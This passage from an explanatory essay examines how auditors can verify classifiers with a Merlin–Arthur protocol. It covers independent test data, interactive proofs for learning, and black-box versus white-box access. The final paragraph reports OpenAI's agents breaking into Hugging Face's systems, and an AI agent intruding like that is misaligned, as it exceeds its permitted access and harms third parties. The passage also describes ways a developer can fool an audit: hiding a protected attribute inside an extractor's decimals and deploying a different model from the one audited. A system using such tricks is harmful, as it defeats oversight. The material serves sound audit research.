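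For the census classifier, the auditor would not have to assume anything about Morgana's relative success rate α or the asymmetric feature correlation κ. Trying all 11 attributes on all 9,826 people takes about 108,000 queries and finds every attribute that fools Arthur, so α is at least 1. Because each person has only 11 attributes that Merlin could send, κ is at most 11.

However, the soundness requirement would have to be stricter than in the experiment. With a completeness error of 5%, a soundness of 90% guarantees an average precision of 0.85 if κ is 1, but only 0.41 if κ is 11, which is less than the 0.5 of a Merlin who sends nothing. Increasing soundness to 99% raises the guarantee back to 0.85 even if κ is 11.

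If Merlin may send up to seven of 14 attributes, the same search takes about 97 million queries. The auditor still has to trust an assumption about κ.

### Independent test data

A developer who chooses the test cases can leave out unfavorable ones. If Morgana would succeed on 50 of 1,000 applications and the developer drops 40 of those 50, the measured soundness error falls from 5% to about 1%. A developer who knows the test cases in advance can also adjust the model's answers to them. The auditor therefore needs undisclosed cases from an independent source. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating both error rates to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 22,000 cases per class.

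Theory on verifying machine learning also gives the verifier its own data. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study a developer who claims to have found an accurate model. The verifier draws labelled samples independently and should accept a model h from a family H only if

error(h) ≤ (smallest error in H) + ε.

An honest developer must be able to convince the verifier with high probability. A dishonest one, even with unlimited computing power, must have only a small chance of getting the verifier to accept a worse model.

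If some model in the family makes no errors, the verifier only has to test h on a modest number of samples. Otherwise the verifier also needs to know how good the best model is, since an error rate of 15% may be excellent or poor. The developer can help with this. In an invented example, each rule in the family approves every loan applicant above some credit score. The developer claims that 15% of all applicants scored below 500 but would repay, and another 15% scored above 600 but would default. A cut-off of 500 or more wrongly rejects the whole first group, and a lower cut-off wrongly approves the whole second group, so every rule is wrong for at least 15% of applicants. The verifier can check the two percentages on a small sample.

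For a family with d such cut-offs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that verification takes roughly √d samples, while learning takes on the order of d. With d = 10,000, verification needs about a hundredth as many samples as learning, ignoring constants and logarithms. The protocol allows errors up to about twice the smallest possible. Goldwasser and colleagues also construct a family for which verification takes about as many samples as learning, so the reduction depends on the problem. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives further protocols in which a prover's help lets verification use fewer resources than learning.

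The soundness theorem covers every possible prover, but it concerns only the classifier's accuracy. If the verifier's samples contain the grey cubes, a classifier that relies on the colour grey will still pass. An auditor checking for the intended concepts needs independent data for the same reason this verifier does, and also needs data in which the suspected shortcut fails.

### Access to Arthur and the extractor

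An auditor can measure soundness only if Morgana can send partial inputs directly to Arthur. This is impossible if the developer offers only a service that takes whole applications and returns decisions, because Merlin then selects everything Arthur receives. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) lists this problem among the limits of black-box access, in which an auditor can only send inputs to a system and observe its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect and use the model's weights, activations and gradients.

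The difference affects how well Morgana can search. The developer's Merlin can use gradients, which indicate how Arthur's answer would change if a feature were slightly stronger or weaker. A Morgana without gradients has to search by trial and error, so α may be far below 1 on large inputs. Casper and colleagues suggest a compromise in which auditors run gradient-based searches on the developer's servers but cannot copy the weights.

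*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access, arguing that it is the minimum for an informative audit and avoids some of the risks of deeper access. For a classifier with a dozen attributes, black-box access to Arthur is enough because exhaustive search needs no gradients.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the trade-offs between access, data and computing power by training networks to act as auditors. One task was to estimate how far a classifier's average predictions for two groups differ. In that task, more queries and a larger auditing network helped more than access to the classifier's internals. They conclude that an auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with more data or computing power. Their results apply only to the auditing networks they tried, so a better method might need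 less of all three.

For classifiers that use concepts, the auditor must also control the vocabulary and the extractor. If "sex" is not in the vocabulary, Merlin cannot reveal it. A dishonest developer could also design the extractor to encode sex under another concept's name, a form of concept leakage. Suppose the extractor reports 40.0 weekly hours for men and 40.1 for women. Merlin sends "working hours", Arthur infers sex from the decimal, and Morgana cannot find 40.1 in any man's record. Completeness and soundness are perfect and the feature is fully informative, but its name is misleading. An auditor could detect this by running the extractor on independently labelled examples. The auditor could also round the hours before Arthur receives them, and if completeness then collapses, Arthur depended on the decimals.

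### The audited model and the deployed one

A developer could also pass the audit with one model and use another. Goyal and colleagues studied a small version of this deception with 1,500 simple classifiers. The auditing network had to tell whether a developer had reported the classifier's real response to a query or its response to a different input. Access to the internals mattered most here, and the early layers helped more than the later ones. This is the opposite of their result for group differences, so an auditor who suspects deception should ask for access to the internals first. It is not yet known whether the result holds for large networks.

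Cryptography can also tie the audit to the deployed system. The developer commits to the exact extractor, Merlin and Arthur during the audit, and later proves for each decision that these components produced it, without revealing their weights. This proof does not replace the audit because it shows that the developer ran the promised computation, not that the resulting model is good, as Goldwasser and colleagues explain. Testing alone is also insufficient. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries guarantees nothing about a black-box system without further assumptions.

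Auditors often get much less access than the Merlin–Arthur audit requires. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the most advanced AI systems is often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe the only external investigation after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could pursue only seven questions agreed in advance. OpenAI could redact anything non-public from their report. The researchers could not query the main model involved, so an auditor working under the same terms could not run Morgana.
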